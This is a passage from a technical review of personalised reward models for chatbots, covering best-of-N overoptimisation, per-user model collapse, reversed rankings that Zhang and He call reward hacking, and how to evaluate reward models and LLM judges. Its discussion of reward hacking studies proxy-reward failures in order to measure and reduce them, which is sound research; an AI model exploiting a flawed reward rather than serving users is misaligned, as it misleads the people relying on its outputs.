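| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
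|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from a large N and improved the best result. It worked best at 60% to 80% of the total weight. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model gave better answers than any combination in the table, which is stronger evidence that the reward model was poor there than that the penalty is good. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since Yu and colleagues' examples show the penalty favouring responses that give the answer in the required format, as typical responses tend to do.

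An earlier method, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limits how far the distribution of chosen responses can move from the policy's own. Yu and colleagues note that it prevents a large N from doing harm but rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

A penalty on unusual responses has a drawback for personalisation, because a particular user may want exactly what is unusual for the policy. If the chatbot seldom opens with the answer, the penalty will count against the responses Hanne likes best. It will do the least harm to people with common tastes.

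A penalty on uncertainty about the user's own weights is better suited to the task. The formula that PReF uses to choose questions can supply this penalty, and some personalised reward models learn to predict such uncertainty. In the shrinkage example, Hanne's spurious weight on brevity was 0.41 after ten comparisons, with a standard error of about 0.39. Subtracting twice the standard error changes the reward for each extra unit of brevity from +0.41 to −0.37, so shortening replies no longer raises the reward. After 100 comparisons the standard error would be about 0.19, and a weight of 0.41 would remain just above zero after the same penalty.

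The penalty only reduces errors caused by too little data. If the reward model uses brevity as a proxy for a preference that the shared features can't express, the error remains even as more clicks shrink the penalty.

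## Predicting which users a personalised model will fail

A value of N that works well on average can still make responses worse for some people. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, looked at results for each user and each prompt. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 30 responses to each prompt, guided by examples of the user's earlier writing, and a reward model picked one. The tasks were writing news headlines, titles for scholarly papers, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts.

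The true reward was a response's word overlap with the text the user had written. Users then don't need to label anything, because one old headline is enough to score 30 new ones. But as with LaMP, which supplied two of the tasks, this measures how well a response imitates the user's writing, not what the user likes to read. The researchers also picked the users with the longest histories, 30 for headlines and titles and 20 for the longer tasks. The reward models learned from up to several thousand scored responses per user and no comparisons, so even the users whose models failed had supplied far more data than Hanne ever will.

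### Collapse and reversed rankings

Zhang and He compared a global reward model with a separate reward model for each user. On headlines, neither did much better than picking a response at random. Zhang and He traced this to two failures.

A reward model has collapsed for a user if its scores have a correlation below 0.1 with the true scores. Typically the model gives every response nearly the same score, so best-of-N picks almost at random. A prompt has a reversed ranking if the model's scores for the responses to that prompt correlate negatively with the true scores, so the model tends to score worse responses higher. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but it differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

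Suppose Hanne's reward model favours brevity and she asks for a planting calendar for the whole year. Shorter responses leave out months, so the higher-scoring of two responses is worse, on average, than a single response, and the highest-scoring of 30 is worse still. In ordinary overoptimisation, the model ranks typical responses correctly and misranks only extreme ones, so the true reward rises before it falls as the number of responses, N, increases. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calls this pattern "single-peaked". Reducing N fixes ordinary overoptimisation, but no N above 1 helps when the ranking is reversed.

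### A formula for the gain

If predicted and true scores have a linear relationship with correlation ρ, a response whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average has a true score 2ρ standard deviations above average. Zhang and He combine this with the two failure rates:

gain from N responses ≈ (1 − a) × [(1 − b) × ρ₊ − b × |ρ₋|] × c × s × √(ln N)

The share of users who have collapsed is a, and b is the share of the other users' prompts whose ranking is reversed. The average correlation is ρ₊ on normal prompts and ρ₋ on reversed ones, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and c is a constant. Everything before c is the effective correlation, which is 1 for a perfect selector.

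For the per-user models on headlines, a is 0.20, b is 0.33, and the two correlations are 0.273 and −0.202:

0.80 × (0.67 × 0.273 − 0.33 × 0.202) = 0.80 × 0.116 = 0.093

A third kind of reward model, which also learns how noisy each label is, had no collapsed users and only 8% reversed prompts. Its effective correlation was 0.467. Always choosing the best of 30 headlines raised the average overlap score from 0.129 to 0.230, a gain of 0.101. The formula therefore predicts gains of about 0.009 for the ordinary per-user models and 0.047 for the third kind. The actual gains were about 0.010 and 0.050.

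The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and He measured the correlations on the same held-out prompts whose results they then predicted. Anyone with true scores for those prompts can run best-of-N on them instead of predicting the result. The average error they report, about 3%, is a percentage of the whole overlap score. For the per-user models on headlines, predicting no gain at all would have been off by only about 7% at N = 30.

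The expression in square brackets is the average correlation over prompts, so splitting prompts into normal and reversed ones doesn't change the prediction. The split does make the failure rate look worse, because each headline prompt had only about 25 different responses, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the true correlation were 0.116 on every prompt, nearly 30% of prompts would appear reversed by chance, compared with the 33% observed. But those chance reversals would average about −0.12, and the measured ones averaged −0.20, so some of the measured reversals are probably real.

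### When per-user models do worse than a global one

The table shows the results for all five tasks.

| Task | Collapsed users: global | Collapsed users: per-user | Reversed prompts: global | Reversed prompts: per-user | Effective correlation: global | Effective correlation: per-user | Effective correlation: variance-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 33% | 20% | 45% | 33% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
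| Titles | 17% | 7% | 46% | 37% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0% | 0% | 37% | 17% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Reddit posts | 5% | 25% | 24% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Product reviews | 0% | 25% | 4% | 19% | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

On product reviews, results collapsed for five of the 20 users under the per-user models and for none under the global model. But the average correlation per user was slightly higher for the per-user models (0.43 against 0.40). A developer who looked only at that average would have chosen the per-user models, which were much worse at picking responses.

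The two measures probably disagree because the per-user average combines all of a person's prompts. A reward model can achieve a high correlation by identifying which prompts tend to produce high-scoring responses, but best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt.

Zhang and He describe a trade-off in which global models are stable and per-user models are more personal but riskier. The evidence comes mainly from reviews and Reddit posts, but on headlines and titles the global model had more collapsed users and more reversed prompts. The samples are also small. If both kinds of model were equally prone to collapse, five collapsed review users would all come from the same kind of model about one time in 16.

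The global model's poor results on headlines may be due more to its training than to its lack of a personal component. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, a small ranking model shared by all users picked better responses as N grew to 64, on headlines, titles and seven other datasets. The model received the user's profile, but in the swap test described earlier, it did almost as well with another user's profile. Four public reward models given the same inputs stayed flat on headlines as N grew, and most of them got worse on titles.

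### Which users are at risk

Collapse was more common among headline users whose responses all had similar true scores. Zhang and He split the 30 users into halves by the spread of those scores. Five of the 15 users with a narrow spread collapsed, compared with one of the other 15. Flagging the narrow half would catch five of the six failures, with ten false alarms. On Reddit posts, the spread did not predict collapse, because a quarter of the users in each half collapsed.

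Rankings were also reversed more often when the spread of scores was narrow. The global model reversed the rankings for 43% of Reddit prompts with similar responses, compared with 8% of prompts with more varied ones. Although frequent, these failures matter less because little is lost when all the responses are about equally good.

Hanne's comparisons don't include true scores. The nearest equivalents might be how often she says two responses are about the same, or how often she changes her answer when she sees a pair again. Nobody seems to have tested whether either predicts collapse.

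How people give feedback may matter too. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), responses written with the user's profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 39.5% for silent ones and 38.1% for those who respond little. Work-related and everyday tasks differed by only four percentage points. The users who seem to benefit least from personalisation are also likely to supply the fewest comparisons to learn from.

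*HB-PVI* (2026) counts the people helped and harmed by personalisation in a different field, human activity recognition, with 47 participants and up to ten labels each. Adding a small personal adapter to the shared model noticeably helped 10.6% of them and harmed 4.3%. Personalising both the adapter and the output layer helped the most people, up to 21.3%, but harmed up to 31.9%. When only the output layer was personalised, increasing the labels from one to ten helped more people and also harmed more, while the average effect stayed near zero. An average near zero can therefore mean either that personalisation has no effect or that its benefits and harms cancel out.

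### Unlucky users look like failures

Looking at the worst-served users is a misleading way to find such harm when each user has only a few test comparisons. Cai and colleagues report that their reward model averages 64.9% accuracy for new PRISM users but only 37.9% for the worst tenth of them. They treat these users as hard to learn, with unusual or inconsistent preferences.

Chance alone could produce nearly the same figures. In another split of PRISM, new users have about nine test comparisons each. If that holds here too, a model with a 65% chance of being right on every comparison, whoever the user is, will still get only three or four right for some users. Those users will make up the worst tenth.

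| Users with the lowest accuracy | Reported accuracy | Expected if the model is 65% accurate for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 42% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 53% |

The reported figures are not evidence that the model serves some users badly, so some of the extra weight that training gives to users with high losses may go to people whose losses were high by chance. This doesn't prove that the model serves everyone equally well, since the number of test comparisons comes from a different study.

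A developer can distinguish users the model is failing from users who were unlucky by splitting each user's test comparisons in half, finding the worst tenth of users on one half and measuring their accuracy on the other. Their accuracy should return to 65% if they were unlucky and stay low if the model is failing them. The evidence of failure is more credible for Zhang and He's collapsed users than for Cai and colleagues' worst tenth, because each user's correlation in Zhang and He's study is based on hundreds of scored responses.

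### Learning how noisy each label is

Zhang and He's best reward model predicts two numbers for each response, a score m and a variance v, which represents how far the true score y is likely to be from m. Training minimises

½ ln v + (y − m)² / (2v)

The second term divides the squared error by v, so a larger variance reduces the penalty for an error. The first term grows with v, which keeps the model from predicting a large variance everywhere. Raising v from 0.01 to 0.04 adds 0.69 to the first term. This increases the total loss for a response with an error of 0.1, where the second term falls by only 0.38, but reduces it for an error of 0.2, where the second term falls by 1.5.

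The variance also controls how strongly each label changes the score. Each label changes m in proportion to (y − m) / v, so the same error has a quarter of the effect when v is 0.04 instead of 0.01. Labels that don't fit with the rest of the data lose influence, so the model is less likely to learn a spurious feature to explain them.

With this method, no user collapsed on any task, and the average share of reversed prompts fell from 25% to 6%. Zhang and He say the variance prevents collapse by weakening the training signal for users whose scores are hard to tell apart, but this seems doubtful. When a user's true scores are all similar, the errors are small, so the learned variance should be small too, and dividing by it would strengthen the signal. The stronger signal could be why the method helps, because small differences between responses would have more effect on training.

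The variance also isn't the only ingredient. On headlines, selecting from 30 responses gave these overlap scores:

| Training objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.139 |
| Squared error and a ranking term | 0.139 |
| Learned variance | 0.156 |
| Learned variance and a ranking term | 0.179 |

The ranking term penalises the model when it fails to score the better of two good responses clearly higher. It did not help the squared-error model, but it accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.139 to 0.179. According to the paper's list of settings, the variance-learning models also trained with a lower adapter learning rate and with early stopping, which the ordinary per-user models lacked. Some of the benefit may come from these training differences.

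A model that can discount what it can't predict may fail to learn it. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network with the same kind of loss to fit a simple wave with almost no noise. It still fitted the wave badly after 10 million updates, while squared error gave an optimal fit in 100,000. The network had assigned a high variance to a part of the curve that was hard to fit, and so stopped learning it. In a test on predicting how objects move, the examples it ignored were the most important ones. For Hanne, the equivalent would be a model that treats her most distinctive preferences as noise because they don't fit what it learned from everyone else.

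Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by a power of its variance v, which is treated as a fixed number. With a power of one half, the push on m becomes (y − m) / √v, so uncertain examples lose less influence. They found that this power was generally the best compromise.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* applies a similar idea to comparisons. It uses the factorised model and measures how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across the shared features, weighted by the user's weights. If the average difference is d and the variance across features is v, the predicted probability of the choice is σ(d / √(1 + πv/8)). Suppose response A scores 3 higher than response B on one feature and 1 lower on another, and the user weights both equally. The average difference is 1 and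 the variance is 4, and accounting for the variance lowers the predicted probability that the user picks A from 73% to 65%. Replacing the loss based on this probability with the ordinary one lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the global model's 60.1%.

Zhang and He also tried using the learned variance to choose between responses, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the score. None of these methods beat the score alone, which reached 0.179 at N = 30. Subtracting two standard deviations gave 0.169, and discarding the most uncertain tenth of responses gave 0.173. The learned variance mostly reflects how predictable a response's label is, and more data from the user wouldn't necessarily reduce it. These results therefore aren't strong evidence against the pessimistic scoring rules described earlier, which penalise uncertainty caused by a lack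 of data.

### Fewer parameters or more data

Smaller adapters did not fix the ordinary per-user models, which suggests that having too many parameters for the data was not the main reason they failed. Zhang and He tried ranks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on headlines, and the overlap score stayed between 0.136 and 0.139. At rank 2, the collapse rate was still 20% and the share of reversed prompts was still 32%.

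That is evidence against simple overfitting that could be cured by cutting parameters, but it doesn't rule out overfitting altogether. A per-user model at rank 8 has about 4.6 million parameters, and even a quarter of that is more than a million, so the test provides little evidence about models with eight weights per user.

For the variance-learning model, removing the adapter and keeping only the user's output layers cut its share of the possible gain from 49% to 17%. A larger personal component can evidently help when there are thousands of scored responses per user.

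The researchers also trained the variance-learning model on part of each user's headline data. A random pick scores about 0.128 in this test.

| Measure | A tenth of the data | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true scores | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.887 | 0.916 |
| Overlap score, best of 5 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Overlap score, best of 10 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.166 |
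| Overlap score, best of 15 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| Overlap score, best of 30 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.179 |

The published table gives only the result at N = 30 for the full data. The other three overlap scores in that column come from the test of selection rules, which has the same result at N = 30 and seems to use the same model.

With a tenth of the data, the score peaks at N = 5 and loses most of its gain by N = 30. With half the data, it peaks at N = 15, and with all the data it is still rising at N = 30. We would expect this pattern if more data let a reward model withstand more optimisation, but the formula can't produce it because N enters only through √(ln N). However, the score falls by only 0.001 to 0.004 after each peak, and repeated runs of the main experiments varied by up to 0.007, so the peaks could be noise.

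The jump in the last column is also suspicious. Going from 50% to 100% of the data raised the correlation by only 0.029 but roughly quadrupled the gain at N = 30, while going from 25% to 50% raised the correlation by 0.106 and the gain by much less. The full-data model may have had different training settings, such as the ranking term, which raised the score from 0.156 to 0.179 without changing the correlation.

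### Data and optimisation together

This is the only published test found that varies both the amount of data per user and the strength of optimisation enough to trace a curve. It uses graded scores, probably up to 240 per user even in its smallest condition. No similar experiment seems to exist that uses comparisons instead of scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* groups PRISM users by how many comparisons they have, but keeps N fixed at 8. Its method beats the other methods even for users with three to five comparisons. A language model wrote the eight responses in eight different styles, which makes choosing between them easier than choosing between eight similar drafts, and another language model judged the results.

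*Rethinking Personalized Generation* groups users by the length of their history, with N fixed at 64. Overlap scores rose from 0.410 to 0.478 for tweets and from 0.369 to 0.410 for titles between the shortest and longest histories. For headlines, they rose from 0.150 to 0.195, then dropped to 0.139 for users with at least 100 past headlines. The groups contain different people, so the drop may be due more to the kind of person who writes that many headlines than to the length of their history.

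The closest study that uses comparisons is *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), in which users compare responses from a pool and the number of questions varies. The main-text experiments use pools of 20. Win rates stayed high in one further test with a pool of 1,000, but two pool sizes are too few to show where win rates peak as the pool grows.

The suggestion that N should increase with the number of comparisons a user has provided therefore remains untested on real users. A fairly small experiment could test it. A developer could fit reward models to 5, 10, 20 and 50 comparisons from each of the same 100 people, use each model with N = 4, 16, 64 and 256, and have every person compare the 16 selected responses with unselected ones. This would take 1,600 judgements, and the win rate for each combination would have a standard error of about five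 percentage points.

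## Evaluating the responses and not only the reward model

An experiment like that is expensive because people have to judge the responses each reward model selects. Most papers on personalised reward models report ranking accuracy instead, which needs only existing comparisons. But a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still select bad responses.

### Why an accurate reward model can choose badly

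Suppose the chatbot writes 16 replies to one of Hanne's questions, which makes 120 possible pairs. One reward model ranks the worst reply first and the other 15 in the right order. It gets only the 15 pairs containing the worst reply wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%, yet best-of-16 picks that reply. Another reward model ranks the best eight replies correctly and reverses the order of the other eight. Its accuracy is 76.7%, but best-of-16 picks the best reply.

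Held-out comparisons seldom expose an error like the first model's, because the replies it overrates are rare among ordinary responses, whereas optimisation selects for them.

Findings on global reward models conflict about how much accuracy matters. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the resulting policy, and that reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. But in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of general response quality, accuracy strongly predicted results with best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models.

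The size of the score differences may explain part of this. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses their size. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 between two replies multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 1.1 at the optimum, and a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000, although ranking accuracy is the same in both cases. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studied this by training reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. *RewardBench 2* summarises the result as showing that both the accuracy and the variance of the scores affect the outcome of reinforcement learning.

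### From ranking pairs to steering a policy

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) evaluated both personalised reward models and the text they help produce. They retrained LoRe, PAL, VPL and PReF, along with a simple method that gives each user a small separate network, and compared them with global reward models. The reward models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and the policies had up to 7 billion.

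They used reward-guided decoding because they considered fine-tuning a policy for every user too expensive and best-of-N too slow. At each step, the system takes the policy's most probable next words and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(word | text so far) + w × r_u(text so far + word)

where π is the policy, r_u is the user's reward and w sets how much the reward counts. A reward model trained on finished replies therefore has to score fragments such as "Apple trees are usually", which contain little evidence of whether Hanne will like the rest.

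The researchers introduced policy accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the combined score is higher for the response the user chose. It can be low even when the reward model ranks the responses correctly. Suppose the policy's average log probability per word is −1.2 for Hanne's chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. With w = 0.1, the combined scores are −1.05 and −0.95, so the rejected response still scores higher. Raising w to 0.5 changes the scores to −0.45 and −0.75, which puts the chosen response ahead.

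The table shows results for new users, in per cent. These users had 100 comparisons each on Reddit TLDR, an average of 14.5 on PRISM, and about 49 on Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that Rezk and colleagues built.

| Reward model | TLDR: ranking accuracy | TLDR: policy accuracy, 1.7B policy | PRISM, full test set: ranking accuracy | Pref-LaMP: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 73.7 | 60.3 | 64.5 | 85.0 |
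| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.0 | 56.5 | 65.6 |
| LoRe, alternating training | – | – | 60.3 | 85.0 |
| PAL | 87.0 | – | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 49.7 | 62.7 | 51.5 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 43.6 |
| Separate network per user | 76.8 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 65.3 |

On TLDR, ranking accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. Kendall's tau between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the policy. This is weak evidence by itself, because with only eight methods to rank, chance alone would give tau a standard deviation of about 0.29. The true relationship could be absent or fairly strong.

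The separate networks ranked 77% of comparisons correctly, but the policy they steered scored only 55%, below the 65% it scored without any reward. LoRe, by contrast, kept almost all of its accuracy.

LoRe's success probably depends on a population whose preferences are unusually easy to model. Rezk and colleagues describe the TLDR preferences as binary and stylistic, and PAL's 87% is far above the roughly 70% that other researchers have reached on the annotators' real choices. The labels may be the length-based ones from PAL's test.

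On PRISM, the global model beat every personal model. In the paper's main evaluation, its accuracy was 77.9%, against 52.8% to 74.3% for the personal models. But to save computation, that evaluation used only one comparison from each of 139 users, so the lead over the best personal model amounts to five comparisons. On the full test set, the lead shrank to 1.8 points, 64.5% against 62.7%. The global model's accuracy was 13 points higher on the subset than on the full set, a difference of more than three standard errors, so the subset was also easier than the rest of the data.

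Rezk and colleagues also describe a complete reversal on this subset, with VPL steering the policy best even though it ranks pairs much less accurately than the global model. VPL's policy accuracy was slightly higher than the global model's with the two smaller policies and slightly lower with the two larger ones. The gaps were at most two points, and the standard error is about four.

### Comparing the output with what users wrote

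Pref-LaMP lets researchers judge generated text without a reward model. It uses the part of LaMP that pairs researchers' paper abstracts with the titles they wrote. In each comparison, the chosen title is the author's own, and the rejected title belongs to a similar abstract by someone else. In an earlier version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could recognise the machine text, so the final version uses only titles written by people.

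This solution creates another shortcut, because the rejected title describes a different paper. A reward model can pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing the author's taste. This shortcut probably explains how the global model reached 85%, and it makes the personal models' results hard to interpret. VPL scored below chance on a task that requires no personal information, which suggests that its training failed.

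The more useful part of the benchmark is the comparison of generated titles with the authors' own. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share. If an author wrote "Pruning old apple trees in late winter" and the system writes "Late winter pruning of old apple trees", six of the seven words match and the score is 86 out of 100. These are the averages for policies of different sizes:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
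|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by the global reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by averaged per-user networks | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The three reward models in the table had ranking accuracies of 85%, 66% and 67%, yet their output scores were almost identical at every size. Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy does not guarantee the quality of the output.

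Another explanation is that the rewards hardly affected the choice of words. The researchers chose w partly by its effect on ROUGE-1, which favours a weight small enough not to lower that score. If w was close to zero, all three systems would have written nearly the same titles, and their small lead over the unsteered policy could come from a difference in how they and the policy pick words. The experiment would then show that guided decoding made little use of the rewards, but not whether a more accurate reward model would help a system that did use them.

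Rezk and colleagues also point out that LoRe with alternating training had the best ranking accuracy of any personal model but produced worse titles, averaging 41.1 at 7B. A single failed run seems to have lowered that average. The standard deviation was 8.4, which is what three runs would give if two scored about 45.9, like the other methods, and one scored about 31.4. The same pattern fits the averages at the other three sizes.

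Retrieved examples helped the larger policies most. With the 7B policy, retrieval beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, but with the 0.5B and 1.5B policies it did worse. Some of the gain may not come from personalisation, since an author's past title on the same subject supplies useful vocabulary. Retrieving examples from other researchers in the same field would have tested this. Still, a developer with a policy of 3 billion parameters or more should try retrieval before building a reward model, because it is simpler and did better here.

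### When a reward model judges its own output

Many papers on reward-guided decoding score the output with the same reward model that guided it. Rezk and colleagues did the same to show how misleading this is. With a 7B model, the global reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 overlap with the authors' titles rose only from 45.5 to 46.0. GenARM, a global reward model designed to score text word by word, scored its guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, but their overlap with the authors' titles was slightly lower than without guidance.

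Evaluating responses with the same reward model that selected them is circular, because the errors that led the system to choose a response also raise its score in the test. Even a reward model that assigns scores at random would appear to succeed. If it picks the best of 16 responses and then compares that response with a fresh one, it will score its pick higher 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time, although a user would prefer the pick only half the time.

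A different reward model trained on the same comparisons may share the first one's mistakes, as can happen within an ensemble, so it is not necessarily an independent check.

### Whether personal models beat global ones

Developers of personal methods have reported clear gains over global models, and Rezk and colleagues try to explain the conflict. The code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe had the formatting bug described earlier and does not reproduce their reported gains on PRISM. PReF learns from overlaps between users' choices, but real PRISM users almost never judged the same pair. PReF's version of PRISM instead has 1,809 response pairs, each labelled by GPT-4o-mini for exactly 50 users. PAL and VPL were tested on other data.

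The negative results have weaknesses too. Rezk and colleagues trained small reward models from ordinary language models, whereas LoRe's alternating version was designed to start from Skywork-Reward, which had already been trained to score response quality. They also had to alter PReF so that it could score single responses. Several of their personal models performed at chance, so better training might close some of the gap.

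There seems to be no reply from the original developers and no direct replication, but other studies provide partial checks. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' personal model beat a global one by 0.7 points, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a lead of 1.7 points. Together with the 1.8-point deficit in Rezk and colleagues' study, these results suggest that the average difference on PRISM is small and that its direction depends on the implementation.

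In a comparison in *Personalized RewardBench*, the winning method depends on the base model. With Llama 3.2 3B, a plain Bradley–Terry model without a description of the user scored 69% to 71% across three subject areas, while VPL with a description scored 56% to 57%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the plain model scored only 58% to 61%, while VPL scored 63% to 71%. The plain 3B model beat every personalised model of either size in all three areas, although the 8B results alone would have shown a clear win for personalisation.

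The decoding method also matters. In the best-of-64 tests from *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, the upper limit comes from always picking the response with the most word overlap. Four public reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters achieved at most 23% of the possible gain on any of the nine datasets, and none on the three with long answers.

Small reward models trained for the task did much better. On Amazon reviews, the trained personal methods had overlap scores from 0.250 (LoRe) to 0.269 (GPO), whereas a SynthesizeMe judge scored 0.196, close to a random pick. So the reward model can matter a great deal when the system actually uses its scores. But the swap test described earlier suggests that the gain came mostly from learning the task.

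Word overlap is a crude measure in all these tests. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* also compared two common measures of overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU, and found that the same response out of 64 scored best on both in only 12% to 37% of cases. This agreement is far above chance, but low enough that a small difference on one measure is not good evidence that users would notice an improvement. Overlap also measures imitation rather than what the user likes to read, a distinction that matters more for explanations than for titles.

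### A benchmark built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* covers long answers to 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of what the user wanted from an answer, based on their own account of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response meant to satisfy the list and a rejected response meant to avoid it. Human annotators rated how well each response met these criteria on a scale of 1 to 5, and the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

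General quality differs somewhat between the benchmark's chosen and rejected responses, although the benchmark is meant to hold it constant. In the society and culture section, chosen responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.30. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "but" could also identify the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time.

No reward model scored above 76%. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72% to 76% across the three areas, and 98% to 99% when it was given the personal criteria. The standard test withholds the user's history. Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy, but having a separate model first turn it into a list of likely criteria eliminated this loss and often raised accuracy above the level reached without any history.

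The benchmark paper claims that the benchmark's scores predict how well a reward model will work after optimisation. It tested six global reward models with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, using best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. Another language model then scored the responses against the personal criteria.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score after best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
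|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The unoptimised policy scored 0.136. The most accurate reward model gave the best results, but the least accurate one was a close second with both methods. Spearman's correlation between the benchmark ranking and the final ranking was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Randomly ordering six models would give correlations at least this high about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for reinforcement learning. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise the correlations to 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, so six models are too few to establish whether the benchmark ranking predicts the final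 one.

*Personalized RewardBench* predicted the results of the final test better than the Chatbot Arena and PRISM comparisons from SynthesizeMe, whose correlations with those results were between 0.03 and 0.14. But it had an advantage, because the final test used the benchmark's own questions and criteria.

Averaging the reinforcement learning results also hides large differences between topics. This training had no KL penalty. With Skywork-V2 8B as the reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on society and culture, even though the reward model was more accurate on society and culture (72% against 67%).

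### Who should judge the responses

Language models can judge thousands of responses cheaply, but they are biased towards responses that use stored memories or other kinds of visible personalisation. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had five language models write personalised responses using facts about real users that annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators compared these with generic responses and rated the personalised response equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

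Every language-model judge rated the personalised responses higher than people did. Several open-weight judges favoured responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the annotators were almost indifferent to such mentions. Models that mentioned these facts more often in their own writing also rewarded them more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models). A judge from the same family as the policy may therefore give the policy's responses higher ratings for habits the two models share.

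The judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.37 at best, which is less bad than it looks because the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If the judges were compared with the average of the three annotators, we would expect even a fourth annotator to correlate with that average at only about 0.44. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, so their agreement is a poor substitute for the users' own opinions. The consistent inflation of the judges' ratings is a bigger problem than the low correlation, because collecting more ratings from the same judge won't remove it.

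### An evaluation protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the whole system in five steps.

1. **Set aside new users.** Keep all their data out of the shared model and out of every choice of settings, including w and N. Fit their personal weights to a realistic number of comparisons, such as ten, and test on later conversations.
2. **Include strong baselines.** Compare the personal model with an unoptimised policy, a global reward model and retrieved examples in the prompt. The global model needs the same base model, training data and effort on tuning. Adding a version with another user's history shows whether any gain is personal.
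3. **Generate the responses as the product will.** Use the same policy and decoding method, and try several strengths of optimisation. Check that the reward changes the output, because two systems that write nearly the same text can't reveal which reward model is better.
4. **Use independent evidence of quality.** The best judge is the user, who should see the responses in random order without knowing which system wrote them. Where users write the same kind of text as the system, their own writing can stand in. If a language model has to judge, it should come from a different family from the policy and the reward model, and the developer should check it against a sample of users' own choices, including pairs where the generic response won.
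5. **Report results for individual users as well as the average.** Show how many people the personal model serves better and worse than the global one, and how the worst-served users fare.

For the fourth step, a developer needs about 780 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% over the global model, or about 200 if the true win rate is 60%. Several judgements from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, so recruiting more users is better than asking each user for more judgements.

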